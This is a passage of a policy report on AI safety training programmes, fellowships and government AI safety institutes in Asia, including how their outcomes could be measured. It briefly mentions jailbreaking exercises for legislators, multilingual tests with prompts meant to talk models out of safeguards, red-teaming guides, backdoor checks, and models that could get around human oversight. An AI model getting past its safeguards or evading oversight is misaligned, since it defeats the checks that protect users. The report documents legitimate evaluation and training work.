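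ML4Good, which the French group EffiSciences started, runs eight-day residential courses and pays all the costs. It looks for people who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*, by a participant, describes what was probably its first course in Asia. The 14 participants came from Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, China and Japan. Lectures, programming and discussions usually ran from 9 a.m. to 7.30 p.m., and participants had about 10 hours for a final project. Many used that time to arrange ways to hold each other to their plans after the course. The writer had doubted whether to enter the field at all, and left convinced that an advanced degree was not necessary to begin. The course is too short to train a researcher, but it may lead participants to apply for something longer. AI Safety Hong Kong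 has since agreed to be the local partner for ML4Good's first course in the city.

### Fellowships in India

India has far more software engineers than the Philippines, and its main early fellowships were for people already close to doing research. Axiom Futures, a project of the training organisation Impact Academy, launched a two-month full-time fellowship in June 2024. Fellows worked on an alignment project with a mentor from an established laboratory or institution. They received a stipend, housing and a desk in Bangalore, then spent a week in London. The programme was open to professionals and advanced students, but unlike WhiteBox's, it required them to stop their other work.

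Impact Academy's *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025* advertised a more ambitious scheme, open to applicants worldwide, with three to six months of paid, in-person research at organisations such as FAR.AI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the British government's AI Security Institute. Applicants needed a strong background in machine learning. Fellows who did well might get a permanent job with their host. Placements depended on visas, and Impact Academy offered people whose visas were late space to work at other AI safety offices. Anyone who referred a successful candidate would receive $2,000.

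Neither organisation stated in its announcement how many fellows it had or what they did afterwards, so the Indian programmes' results can't be compared with WhiteBox's. On paper, the Indian programmes offered more money, more time and better-known mentors.

### How to tell whether a course works

Almost every course reports that its participants liked it. WhiteBox's participants gave its training phase 9.5 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it, and those in TARA's pilot gave 9.43. High scores are good for the organisers, since unhappy participants would leave and tell their friends, but they are of little use for comparing courses because nearly all the answers are close to the maximum. People who chose a free course and enjoyed the company may also rate it highly whether or not they learned much. Only 10 of WhiteBox's 13 participants answered, and the other three may have been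 less enthusiastic.

A test measures what people learned more directly than a survey of their confidence, which can rise simply because the vocabulary has become familiar. UP CIDS, a research centre at the University of the Philippines, asked participants in a 2026 bootcamp on explainable AI for public policy about their confidence before and after, and also gave them a long quiz afterwards. Hackathons test whether a team can produce a persuasive piece of work in a few days. A good placing depends on who else entered, and a course that admits olympiad medallists may win prizes without having taught them much.

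The judgement of experienced researchers is probably a better measure of research ability. Mentors in the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, asked about 56 participants, thought that 77% could be the first author of a paper at a top conference and 41% could get an offer from a safety team at an AI company. Former participants graded the research plans. Mentors may be generous to people they have supervised for months, but they have seen the work. Publication is easier to verify, and Anthropic reports that over 65% of the more than 200 people in its fellowship have published work from it. A part-time beginners' course in Manila would score poorly on that measure even if it taught beginners well.

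Funders care most about what people do after a course. Broeren reports that nine of the 15 surveyed graduates from TARA's 2025 pilot (60%) obtained a fellowship or an AI safety job within a year. But 21 people started the course and 19 finished it. If none of the others succeeded, the share falls to 47% of finishers, or 43% of those admitted. These are still good results for a cheap part-time course, but they come from Australia, and TARA's Asian cohorts are too recent to have a similar record.

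The problem is worse in larger surveys. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but only 46% of alumni had replied. The true share of all alumni could be anywhere from about 36% to about 90%, depending on those who did not reply. A later analysis, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, warns that such surveys lean heavily towards successful and engaged alumni.

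Counting another fellowship as a success is also difficult because the fellowship is still training. A place at MATS or Pivotal is stronger evidence than a satisfaction score, since outside selectors chose the person over many others. But *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that over 10% of more than 600 current and former participants in nine advanced fellowships went on to do another one. If WhiteBox counts a graduate's place at Pivotal, and Pivotal counts the same person's place at MATS, both programmes have reported a success before anyone has hired that person.

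None of these measures shows what would have happened without the course. TARA tried to estimate this by asking its 19 finishers how likely they would have been to complete the ARENA material alone. The average answer was 42%, which implies that about eight would have finished it anyway. But people are often bad at predicting their own persistence, and the question covered only finishing the exercises, which matters less than entering the field.

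A comparison group would give a better answer. WhiteBox turned away 40 applicants and TARA's pilot turned away 25, and the organisers could ask them a year or two later what they were doing. If many had found their own way into AI safety, the courses would deserve less credit. This comparison would overstate the courses' effect, because selectors try to pick the people most likely to succeed. It would be fairer for selectors to choose 26 applicants they would gladly teach, admit 13 of them by lot, and follow all 26. Some of those not admitted would take another course, so the result would show how much this course adds to what was already available, which a funder needs to know.

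One small cohort would not be enough to show whether the course had an effect. Suppose six of the 13 people on the course entered the field, compared with three of the 13 who lost the draw. Even if the course had no effect and the same nine people would have entered the field anyway, the draw alone would put six or more of them on the course about one time in five. With six cohorts and the same proportions, chance would produce such a gap well under 1% of the time. TARA runs the same curriculum in several cities at once, so it is the programme in the region best placed to try this.

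### When graduates leave

Organisers would also have to decide how to count people who move abroad. In its goals for 2024, WhiteBox treated a place at MATS as one of the best results a fellow could achieve. But its long-term aim was a research community in Southeast Asia, and a fellow who stayed in California would no longer be part of it. AI Safety Hong Kong lists this "talent leakage" among its main risks. Impact Academy's global fellowship had less of a conflict because it aimed to place people with organisations mostly in the West.

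Higher pay also draws people away. Ajay argues that no middle-sized Asian power can match what American or Chinese employers pay technical staff. Interesting work matters too, and Ajay thinks Singapore and the Philippines keep some people by offering them ambitious problems, while Japan does not explain its work clearly enough. This is one practitioner's impression, and nobody seems to have published figures on how many people trained in Asia leave or return.

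Researchers who leave can still benefit the region. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes a fellowship short enough that someone can attend and then return home with better skills and contacts. Reynoso, a former Pivotal fellow, later spoke with Villasis at the introductory event for Filipinos. People who stay abroad can mentor by video, which was the plan for most of WhiteBox's fellows. For a funder concerned only with global catastrophe, a good researcher may be as useful in London as in Manila, or more useful if the colleagues there are better. Departures do hurt the local group, which needs teachers for its next course, and a government that wants advice from people who know the country.

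TARA recruits people who cannot relocate or study full-time, so its graduates may be more likely to stay in the region. Its published results do not show whether they do, because they count later fellowships together, including SPAR, which is remote, and LASR, which is in London. Reporting each graduate's employer and country two years after the course would show who had stayed and how many had found work in the region, and it would take little work for cohorts of this size. Neo's post at the Singapore AI Safety Institute is the kind of job that could keep an interpretability researcher in Southeast Asia, but it did not exist in 2023.

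## 2024 and 2025: governments set up AI safety institutes

Clement Neo's employer in Singapore is one of several government bodies that grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Officials and AI companies met there to discuss the risks of the most capable models, and Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test them. By February 2025, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, India and China had announced counterparts. These bodies gave the region's new researchers possible employers, and perhaps sources of money, data or access to models.

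### Why the model spread

Japan moved first, with Prime Minister Kishida ordering an institute in December 2023, a month after the summit. It opened the following February. South Korea committed to creating one in May 2024, at a second summit, which it co-hosted with Britain in Seoul. Yoo, Noh and colleagues, at a Korean state institute for software policy, note that Britain, the United States and Japan had agreed to cooperate on testing frameworks and standards and to exchange information and staff. A government without an institute had no obvious body to take part in this cooperation.

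Institutes were also fairly easy to set up politically. They usually can't fine companies or ban products, so ministers who want AI investment have less to fear from them than from a regulator. Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest compared the early institutes in work that Iyer summarises. They thought later institutes, especially in developing countries, might give more weight to innovation and the benefits of AI.

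The British institute also showed that a safety institute can give a government access to models that are not generally available. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it generally, because it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. Satariano and Mozur (2026), in a New York Times report that Asharq Al-Awsat published in Arabic, write that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing. It published results six days after the announcement. But this access went to a well-funded institute. Mint's *AI oversight* (2026) puts its annual budget at about £66 million, and in October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026). No Asian institute is known to have a regular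 budget of that size.

The five Asian governments built quite different things. A dash in this table means that there is no reliable current figure.

| Country | Start | Parent body | Form | Funding | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Trade ministry and Digital Agency | Secretariat inside a public agency | ¥8.8 billion in a one-off budget | About 30 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | University research centre | 50 million Singapore dollars for the whole centre | – |
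| South Korea | November 2024 | Science ministry | Part of a state research institute | – | – |
| India | January 2025 (announced) | Electronics and IT ministry | Hub with partner institutions | – | – |
| China | February 2025 | No single ministry | Association of existing institutions | – | – |

### Japan: a small office with many ministries

Twelve ministries and agencies take part in Japan's institute, along with five technical organisations, according to Japan AISI's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026). A council under the Cabinet Office reviews government policy for the institute, and a steering committee reviews its projects. A secretariat does the daily work inside the IPA, an information technology agency that the trade ministry and the Digital Agency oversee. Akiko Murakami, the executive director, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo.

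Using an existing agency probably helped Japan open an institute within four months of Bletchley, but the arrangement is awkward to run. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute calls itself a "virtual organization". It says that its members follow different rules for managing information and that the many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly.

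The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, reports that it had 31 staff in April 2026, including some who also held posts at the IPA or the research institute RIKEN. The institute's supplementary budget was ¥380 million for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) for fiscal 2025, about 23 times as much. The fiscal 2025 sum is one-off funding for particular tasks, including methods for checking Japanese-language output, safety guidelines for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), research on robots that work with people, and preparations for a dedicated test environment. A national laboratory does the robot research under contract.

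The institute has mostly produced guidance. Its two main guides explain what to look for when evaluating an AI system and how to attack one to find its weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. It revised the evaluation guide in March 2025 and July 2026. Other guides cover data quality, AI incidents and the job of a company's chief AI officer. In September 2025 it also released a free evaluation tool with its source code and test data.

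The Cabinet Office's plan states that the institute has been unable to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, and has in effect only written guides for companies. The institute's annual report presents the free tool as its own work, but the plan credits NEC and other contractors with developing what appears to be the same tool. Another national institute made a dataset that Japan supplied to other countries under the safety institute's name. Nobody at the institute was checking models for hidden backdoors or deliberate political manipulation. The officials blamed a shortage of people and money. They had a reason to stress the weaknesses because they were arguing for expansion, but their examples are specific and the institute's own list of publications fits their description.

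Prime Minister Takaichi called in December 2025 for a staff of 200, about the size of the British institute, but the plan is for 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. In February 2026, officials began asking ministries to lend 13 people for one or two years each. These recruits will know their ministries well, but some will have to leave soon after they learn how testing works. A committee of the governing party had recommended paying specialists more than civil servants, which would probably do more to attract experienced engineers.

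Under the plan, the institute would first build a test environment and then use it to study whether advanced models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, among other risks. The institute already has a cooperation agreement with Anthropic. On 14 July 2026 the cabinet revised its national AI plan, partly in response to Mythos, and again promised to fundamentally strengthen the institute, according to Jiji Press's *サイバー攻撃対策「不断に強化」* (2026).

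### Singapore: a university centre with a national grant

Singapore made an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) sets the basic policy, represents the institute abroad, and shares the technical work with the centre.

The $50 million usually cited as the institute's funding covers more than AI safety. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, the grant comes from IMDA and the National Research Foundation and pays for the Digital Trust Centre. It began in October 2022, more than a year before Bletchley and about a year and a half before the centre became the safety institute. The money also covers other "trust technologies", such as ways for businesses to share data safely, and one of the centre's aims is to train 100 researchers and developers. There is no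 published figure for how much goes to AI safety.

The institute's testing concentrates on whether models behave safely across languages and cultures, and on what happens when AI agents carry out tasks. It worked with Japan on translating safety tests, with Canada on whether an AI model can grade answers consistently in different languages, and with South Korea on whether agents leak private data during routine office work. It also studies social effects, including emotional dependence on chatbots.

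A university is a sensible place for a safety institute. Its researchers can publish, supervise students and work with colleagues in other departments without becoming civil servants. For someone who has finished a course like WhiteBox's, a post there is more like an academic job than a post in a Japanese ministry's agency would be. But a university centre may have less influence over companies than a ministry does, which is presumably one reason IMDA handles outside relations.

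### South Korea: many tests, but none before release

South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state laboratory, and the science ministry oversees its work. On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research institutes joined a consortium to help with its research and evaluations, as The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* (2024) reports.

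Korea AISI's priorities include some of the catastrophic risks that concern the volunteer groups. Its *AI Safety Assessment* mentions models that could help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could get around human oversight. But its *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* also describes the institute's purpose as helping Korean AI companies become more competitive and expand abroad.

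There is no reliable public figure for the institute's own budget. Park (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reports the science ministry's spending plans for 2027, which a member of parliament obtained. The ministry plans to spend 27.4 billion won (roughly $19 million) on AI safety and trust, including work on deepfakes and ethics, which is 36% more than in 2026. It plans to spend 224 times as much on AI performance and infrastructure, up from 36 times as much in 2024.

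South Korea is running a contest to build the best Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams and set aside around 200 billion won for computing, data and staff. It planned to eliminate one team every six months until two remained in the first half of 2027, according to The Korea Times (2025). People sometimes mistakenly describe these six-monthly evaluations as safety evaluations of the country's models.

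Safety was only a small part of the first round, in January 2026. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) describes tests from a state agency, worth 10 points, that covered mathematics, reasoning and understanding of long texts as well as reliability and safety. A set of 13 well-known benchmarks was worth another 20. The ministry removed two teams instead of one. It released the scores from the second round, in August, only after complaints about a "blind evaluation", as Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models, finally* (2026) reports.

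The safety institute runs safety evaluations for this project and also tests other models. It published its first results for a Korean model in December 2025. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana Essence 1.5, from the internet company Kakao, scored higher on several safety tests than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3. Both foreign models were well over a year old by then, which makes the result less impressive.

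By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, all of them after release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a legal channel in South Korea for developers to hand over unreleased models. In the United States, five leading companies were already taking part in pre-release tests. The ministry replied that it was unusual for a government to publish evaluations of commercial models at all. The institute deserves credit for publishing, but although an evaluation after release can warn users and improve the next model, the public can already use anything dangerous in the current one.

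Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, accepts that access is the main problem. Kim says in ZDNet Korea's interview *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026) that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test something, and that it must gain access through diplomacy and new rules. Even with access, the institute could only give evidence to the company and the government, not approve or block a release. Kim wants a test facility that Korean companies could share, cut off from outside networks, and plans a website, perhaps in early 2027, where the public can report harm from AI.

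### India and China: networks of existing institutions

India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, after a public consultation the previous autumn. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. It has a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small central office coordinates the work and universities and other partner institutions do most of it. This suits a country with many engineering institutes spread over several states, and it lets the ministry begin without hiring a large team in Delhi. But each partner has its own students, funders and priorities, so the central office needs money or authority to get them all working on the same problem.

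China's nearest equivalent to a national AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presented itself internationally around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. So far, it has mainly given foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to. Its members do the research and testing under their own names, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did in its work with Concordia.

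This design avoids a contest between Chinese ministries for control of the institute. It also makes the association's contribution hard to assess, because a paper from Tsinghua might have been written without it. If India or China published a list of the projects its central body had started or funded, outsiders could tell how much the network has added.

### A joint test in ten languages

The ten members of the international network of institutes are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. India and China are not members. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and has run three joint tests. The second is the most relevant to Asia because it compared how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

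Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise. The network presented it in Paris in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The two models were Mistral Large, from France, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Anyone could download both, so the institutes didn't need special permission from the developers.

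The teams started with prompts that a safe model should refuse or handle carefully. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, breaches of privacy and intellectual property, and attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The teams translated them into the other languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, and ran them on both models. A language model and people who knew the languages both graded the answers. The institutes compared the two sets of grades to check the automatic grader as well as the models.

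Safeguards worked better in some languages, and against some kinds of harm, than in others. The automatic grader's agreement with human reviewers also varied. Small institutes would like to replace expensive human reviewers with a model, but they could then miss failures in the languages where few people are checking. The exercise also exposed problems with the tests. A literal translation can turn a dangerous request into an odd one that a model refuses for the wrong reason, and reviewers in different countries need clear instructions to grade consistently.

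These results partly support Ee and Kraprayoon's concern about safeguards in less common languages. The test included Malay but no other language native to Southeast Asia, such as Thai, Vietnamese or Tagalog. Both models date from 2024, and developers have changed their safeguards since, so the method is likely to remain useful for longer than the scores.

The other two exercises were also mainly about method. In the first, a pilot in late 2024, members tested a Llama 3 model with two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. They recorded their procedures to see how differences in method affected the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) states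 that three members ran the cybersecurity tests.

In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The new name leaves out "safety". Britain's institute had replaced the word with "security" in February 2025, and the American institute had dropped it in June. Since the San Diego meeting, the network has met in India and Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents a document on good practice from the Seoul meeting.

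Some cooperation is now bilateral. The Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (Akinai, 2026). The published test methods are probably more useful than the meetings to researchers outside government, who can use them to run similar tests in their own languages.

### What outsiders can get from an institute

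An AI safety institute could support a researcher who has finished a part-time course in Tokyo, Seoul or Singapore and wants to study how models behave in Tagalog. It could offer a grant, a job, a fellowship, test data or access to an unreleased model. Asian institutes offer tools and data more readily than money, and none is known to give outsiders access to unreleased models.

Research money is easiest to find in Singapore and India. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre aims partly to help universities and research institutes study trust technologies, so part of its grant can support work outside its own team. But that aim is much broader than AI safety and directed at institutions, so it is of little use to an independent researcher. In October 2024, before India's institute existed, the IndiaAI Mission selected eight outside projects on responsible AI, most of them led by universities. The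 projects covered subjects such as bias and tools for auditing algorithms. A group studying loss of control would have had trouble fitting its work into those categories.

The annual report of Japan's institute describes no open grant competition. The institute pays for outside work through contracts with companies and national laboratories, and it has partnership agreements with five public bodies. Koskinen gives the heavy administrative burden of each payment as one reason volunteer groups in Tokyo receive nothing. Korea's institute describes joint research with its consortium but no open grants, and the Chinese association is not known to fund outsiders either. Scale AI, an American data and testing company, has an agreement with the Korean institute on joint research and data sharing (Scale AI, 2025). An established company can get this kind of partnership much more easily than a new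 charity.

The clearest job opportunities are in Japan, where the institute's growth from about 30 people to 60 means filling about 30 posts. But the institute plans to fill up to 13 of them with officials on loan, and says civil-service conditions make it hard to compete for AI specialists. Neo's career shows that Singapore's institute can hire from the community that grew up around the training courses. Kim says South Korea needs more people who can evaluate AI, including specialists in chemistry and teenage addiction. This suggests there will be jobs, though he expects many to be in private testing companies.

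None of the five institutes is known to run a mentored fellowship like those at MATS or Pivotal. A small one could easily go unnoticed abroad, especially if the institute announced it only in Japanese, Korean or Chinese. Still, the lack of one looks like the most obvious gap. A fellowship would let an institute try out candidates before offering them permanent jobs, and it would give graduates of the courses a next step in Asia.

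The institutes share software more freely. Anyone can download and adapt Japan's evaluation tool, including its data and code. Singapore's Moonshot is also free, and Singapore's institute runs workshops and red-teaming challenges with partners in the region. Japanese companies can also influence the tools. About ten joined a task force on the evaluation tool in October 2025, and around 100 people came to its public meeting in February 2026. More than 30 organisations take part in working groups on robots, healthcare, data quality and certification. These groups are mostly for businesses, so an independent researcher interested in deceptive models would find few colleagues there.

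Access to unreleased models is the one thing volunteers and most universities could not arrange for themselves. South Korea's institute doesn't have it either, and Japan is still building the environment where it hopes to test such models. Kim's shared facility would provide equipment and tools, but it is meant for companies testing their own products. Outside researchers would need a separate agreement with a model's developer to examine that model there.

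### Should a testing body fund outside research?

The British and Canadian institutes have already answered yes. In July 2025 they announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about ¥3 billion, by the Cabinet Office's estimate, for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Asian institutes could do the same on a smaller scale.

The main argument for such grants is that testers learn which methods are missing. A team whose automatic grader fails in Telugu knows what it wants studied, and a linguist in Hyderabad may be better able to study it than anyone the team could hire. Kim partly agrees, saying that his institute cannot do every safety evaluation itself and should help specialist companies grow. Grants would also reach people who do not want to work for a government, or cannot because of their nationality.

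Japan has another reason, because its institute's budget has grown much faster than its staff. The ¥8.8 billion budget comes to about $1.8 million for each person there in April 2026. Much of it will go on equipment and contracts, so the money isn't necessarily idle. But at Koskinen's estimate of $60,000 a year to employ a researcher in Japan, 1% of the budget would pay for about nine researchers for a year, and they could start before the institute solves its hiring problems.

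The argument against giving more grants also draws on Japan. The Cabinet Office complains that the institute uses other people's work because it cannot do enough of its own. If the institute gave away more money, it might remain a small office that manages contracts. Some of its 30 staff would have to write calls for proposals, judge applications, check for conflicts of interest and account for public money, when they might otherwise be testing models. A good evaluation team is also hard to rebuild once it has lost its best members, and other bodies, such as national research councils, already know how to give grants.

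Funding from an institute could also make outside researchers less independent. They are useful partly because they can point out that an institute's test is badly designed, and they may be slower to do so if the institute pays their salaries. The institute might also prefer research that supports its existing methods. Publishing the reviewers' names and letting grantees publish without permission would reduce these risks, although grantees might still hold back criticism because they want another grant.

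Whether an institute should spend more on its own team or on outside grants depends on whether it lacks money or staff. If it could hire good people but can't afford them, it should probably spend any extra money on its own team. If it has money but can't hire quickly enough, outside grants are more attractive. Japan looked closer to the second case in 2026. South Korea is harder to judge without knowing its institute's budget, but the whole ministry's allocation for safety and trust is small enough that a large grant programme would probably compete with testing for money.

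An institute could choose the problems and offer its data and computing equipment, while a research council runs the competition, selecting and paying for the projects. The Singaporean centre is already close to this arrangement, since it is at a university and the National Research Foundation helps fund it. Japan and South Korea also have national research funders that could run such competitions. This would help universities first. A volunteer group with no legal entity would still need a fiscal sponsor.

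## 2024 to 2026: training civil servants

When a safety institute finds that a model's safeguards fail in Malay, it usually can't make anyone act on the finding. Ministries decide what the government buys, what companies must do and what the country argues for abroad, but many of the officials who prepare those decisions have never studied AI. In early 2024, most ASEAN members had no institute to advise them. AI Safety Asia (AISA), a charity, started that year partly to train such officials.

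Governments, technology companies and United Nations bodies have since trained far more officials than AISA has, but mostly to use AI in their own work. In an interview in BIIA's *Southeast Asia's AI edge lies in reading diverse risks*, Kraprayoon argues that civil servants also need to know when to trust or challenge an AI system, and to understand the most advanced systems well enough to see what they mean for cybersecurity, geopolitics and national resilience. Learning to summarise reports with a chatbot may not prepare an official to question a company that wants to run AI agents in a tax office.

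### AI Safety Asia

AISA's founders had more institutional experience than the students and recent graduates who started many of the volunteer groups. Edward Tsoi, the chief executive, had run a startup's Asia-Pacific business and founded a Hong Kong charity that supports education in Myanmar, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tsoi Mang Hin*. Lyantoniette Chua worked in AI policy and, according to The Org's *Lyantoniette Chua*, taught courses for the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risk. Supheakmungkol Sarin, the third co-founder, had worked at Google and the World Economic Forum and advised the World Bank, according to The Org's *Supheakmungkol Sarin*. An early funding proposal names only Chua and Tsoi, so Sarin may have joined a little later.

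Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Asia (AISA)* places the charity in Manila, but AISA issues press releases from Hong Kong, and its staff and contributors come from several countries. The entry lists AISA's aims as reducing both catastrophic risks and "adverse societal impacts", so AISA uses "safety" in both senses.

Its work has three parts, which it calls convening, research and capacity-building. The convening began with online and in-person discussions among officials, companies and academics. For the research part, Lee's *SEA Observatory* proposed a public database of AI laws and policies in Southeast Asia, so that officials in one country could see what neighbouring countries had tried. The database was running by July 2025, when it held 45 documents for Singapore and between 12 and 23 each for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. Some of these documents have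 nothing to do with safety, but an official who has to draft a policy in a month could save a lot of time by starting with the database.

The training includes a fellowship for officials, which AISA was already planning in 2024. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy* (2025) describes the pilot, AISA Scholars, as a 12-week program for early-career government staff and researchers, starting in the Philippines and Indonesia. Participants learn to research AI policy, manage risks and make decisions about AI, and they meet others who do the same work. The entry also describes the academy as being for "mid-senior level civil servants", so it is not entirely clear whom AISA wanted. Junior officials may draft rules but cannot approve them, and the directors who can will struggle to find 12 weeks for a course.

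It is unclear what the syllabus contained, how many people took part, which ministries they came from, or what most of them did next, although one Philippine alumnus later worked on a bill. WhiteBox, by comparison, published its number of applicants, its selection process and its forecasts. AISA may have good reasons to be more discreet, since civil servants might not want the public to know they took a course from a foreign-funded charity. But it could publish totals without naming anyone.

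### What AISA teaches

The best guide to AISA's teaching is a workshop it planned for members of parliament and their staff in Kuala Lumpur on 29 November 2025. *Building National Capacity* lists four AISA trainers, including Sarin, and a timetable from 9.30 a.m. to 1 p.m. Participants would first learn how data, algorithms and computing power drive the rapid growth of AI, and enough of the vocabulary of language models to connect it with risks. They would then try "jailbreaking" a model, or getting it to ignore its safeguards. Finally, they would compare foreign and regional rules for AI and consider what their own countries could use.

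Jailbreaking is a sensible exercise for legislators. Someone who has used prompts to get past a chatbot's restrictions in ten minutes is less likely to accept a company's assurance that the restrictions work. Jailbreaking also requires no programming, unlike most of what the Manila courses taught.

The workshop was part of a conference that drew more than 200 members of parliament and staff from 65 countries, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025). Kenya sent two members and two officials, and the Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives an outside account of the session. The account covers discrimination by automated systems, large-scale misinformation, manipulation, and dependence on AI that foreign powers control. It does not mention loss of human control over AI or biological weapons.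 The account is one delegation's summary, so the trainers may have said more, but the plan lists much the same harms.

Another AISA project deals directly with catastrophic risk. Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025) describes workshops in which leaders in Southeast Asia work through scenarios such as an AI arms race, widespread automation of jobs, or an accident involving a misaligned system. The leaders then write "preparedness playbooks" for their countries. These scenarios are closer to what the early volunteer groups worried about, and they let officials discuss an unfamiliar danger without first agreeing how likely it is. It is unclear how many workshops AISA has run or whether any government has adopted a playbook.

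### The 2,000 people AISA has "engaged"

AI Safety Asia (AISA, 2026) states that it has "engaged" more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries since 2024. The number is plausible, but most of these people probably attended an event rather than a course. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a report by AISA and the Brookings Institution, mentions six roundtables between September 2024 and March 2025 with over 30 panellists and more than 1,000 participants. These roundtables could account for about half of the total. If the 1,000 is the sum of the attendance at each roundtable, anyone who attended three was counted three times.

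The fellowship can account for only a small part of the rest. Even if AISA had run it three times with 30 people each, a high estimate for a new charity, that would make 90 fellows, less than 5% of 2,000. The Kuala Lumpur workshop could not have added many either, because the whole conference had little more than 200 participants, many of them from outside Asia.

Attending a roundtable has some value because it can introduce an official in Vientiane to a counterpart in Singapore, and all 11 countries of Southeast Asia had someone at AISA's series. But listening to a panel for an hour is a much smaller commitment than a 12-week fellowship. AISA's claim would be far more informative if it divided the 2,000 into people who attended an event, people who finished a course, and people who worked with AISA on a policy.

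### Crisis diplomacy in Delhi

AI Safety Asia (AISA) held its most ambitious convening at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. AISA thought an AI emergency would probably cross borders and move faster than diplomacy, and that governments had few arrangements for handling one together. In its grant application, *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, it planned a 55-minute ministerial session. Interested officials could say so at the end, and AISA would schedule calls with them within two weeks. It would hold two or three of these calls in private and send participants a confidential two-to-four-page memo within 10 working days.

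The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI co-hosted the session on 17 February. The speakers included Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley; Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan; Yuko Harayama; Lee Wan Sie of Singapore's IMDA; and Azizjon Azimi, who chairs Tajikistan's AI council. In January AISA had listed Indonesia's vice minister for digital affairs as confirmed, but it did not name him among the speakers afterwards. The final panel does not seem to have included a serving minister. This matters because the project depended on senior officials attending, although some may have been in the audience.

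The speakers worked through three scenarios. In one, a deepfake damages relations between two countries before anyone can show that it is fake. In another, a cyberattack that uses AI spreads from country to country. In the third, an autonomous system operates infrastructure in one country, runs on computers in a second, and causes harm in a third. According to AI Safety Asia, the speakers concluded that governments already know how to cooperate in emergencies, as they do on pandemics and cybersecurity, but that the people who evaluate AI in different countries lack direct channels to each other. Joint testing could help create these channels, because regulators who have worked together are more willing to contact each other.

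This is a good argument for exercises like the institutes' ten-language test. It is harder to apply in Cambodia or Laos, where a foreign regulator might find no technical evaluator to contact, so training would have to come first.

After the session and the calls, AISA aimed to have governments or institutions helping to design three or four concrete proposals, and to have a senior decision-maker's confirmed support for at least one. It is unclear whether AISA met either target. Its press release of 2 March describes the discussion and mentions no proposals, but it came out too early to be evidence of failure, since the two weeks for scheduling calls and the 10 working days for the memo both ran until 3 March.

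The targets are also fairly loose. An "institution" could be a university, and a proposal could be just for a second meeting. The calls and the memo were private, so AISA might have succeeded without outsiders knowing. Officials speak more freely in private, but AISA could still name a proposal once a government had agreed to it. A donor outside the charity had offered $100,000 for the session and a related reception, and has good reason to ask whether AISA met its targets.

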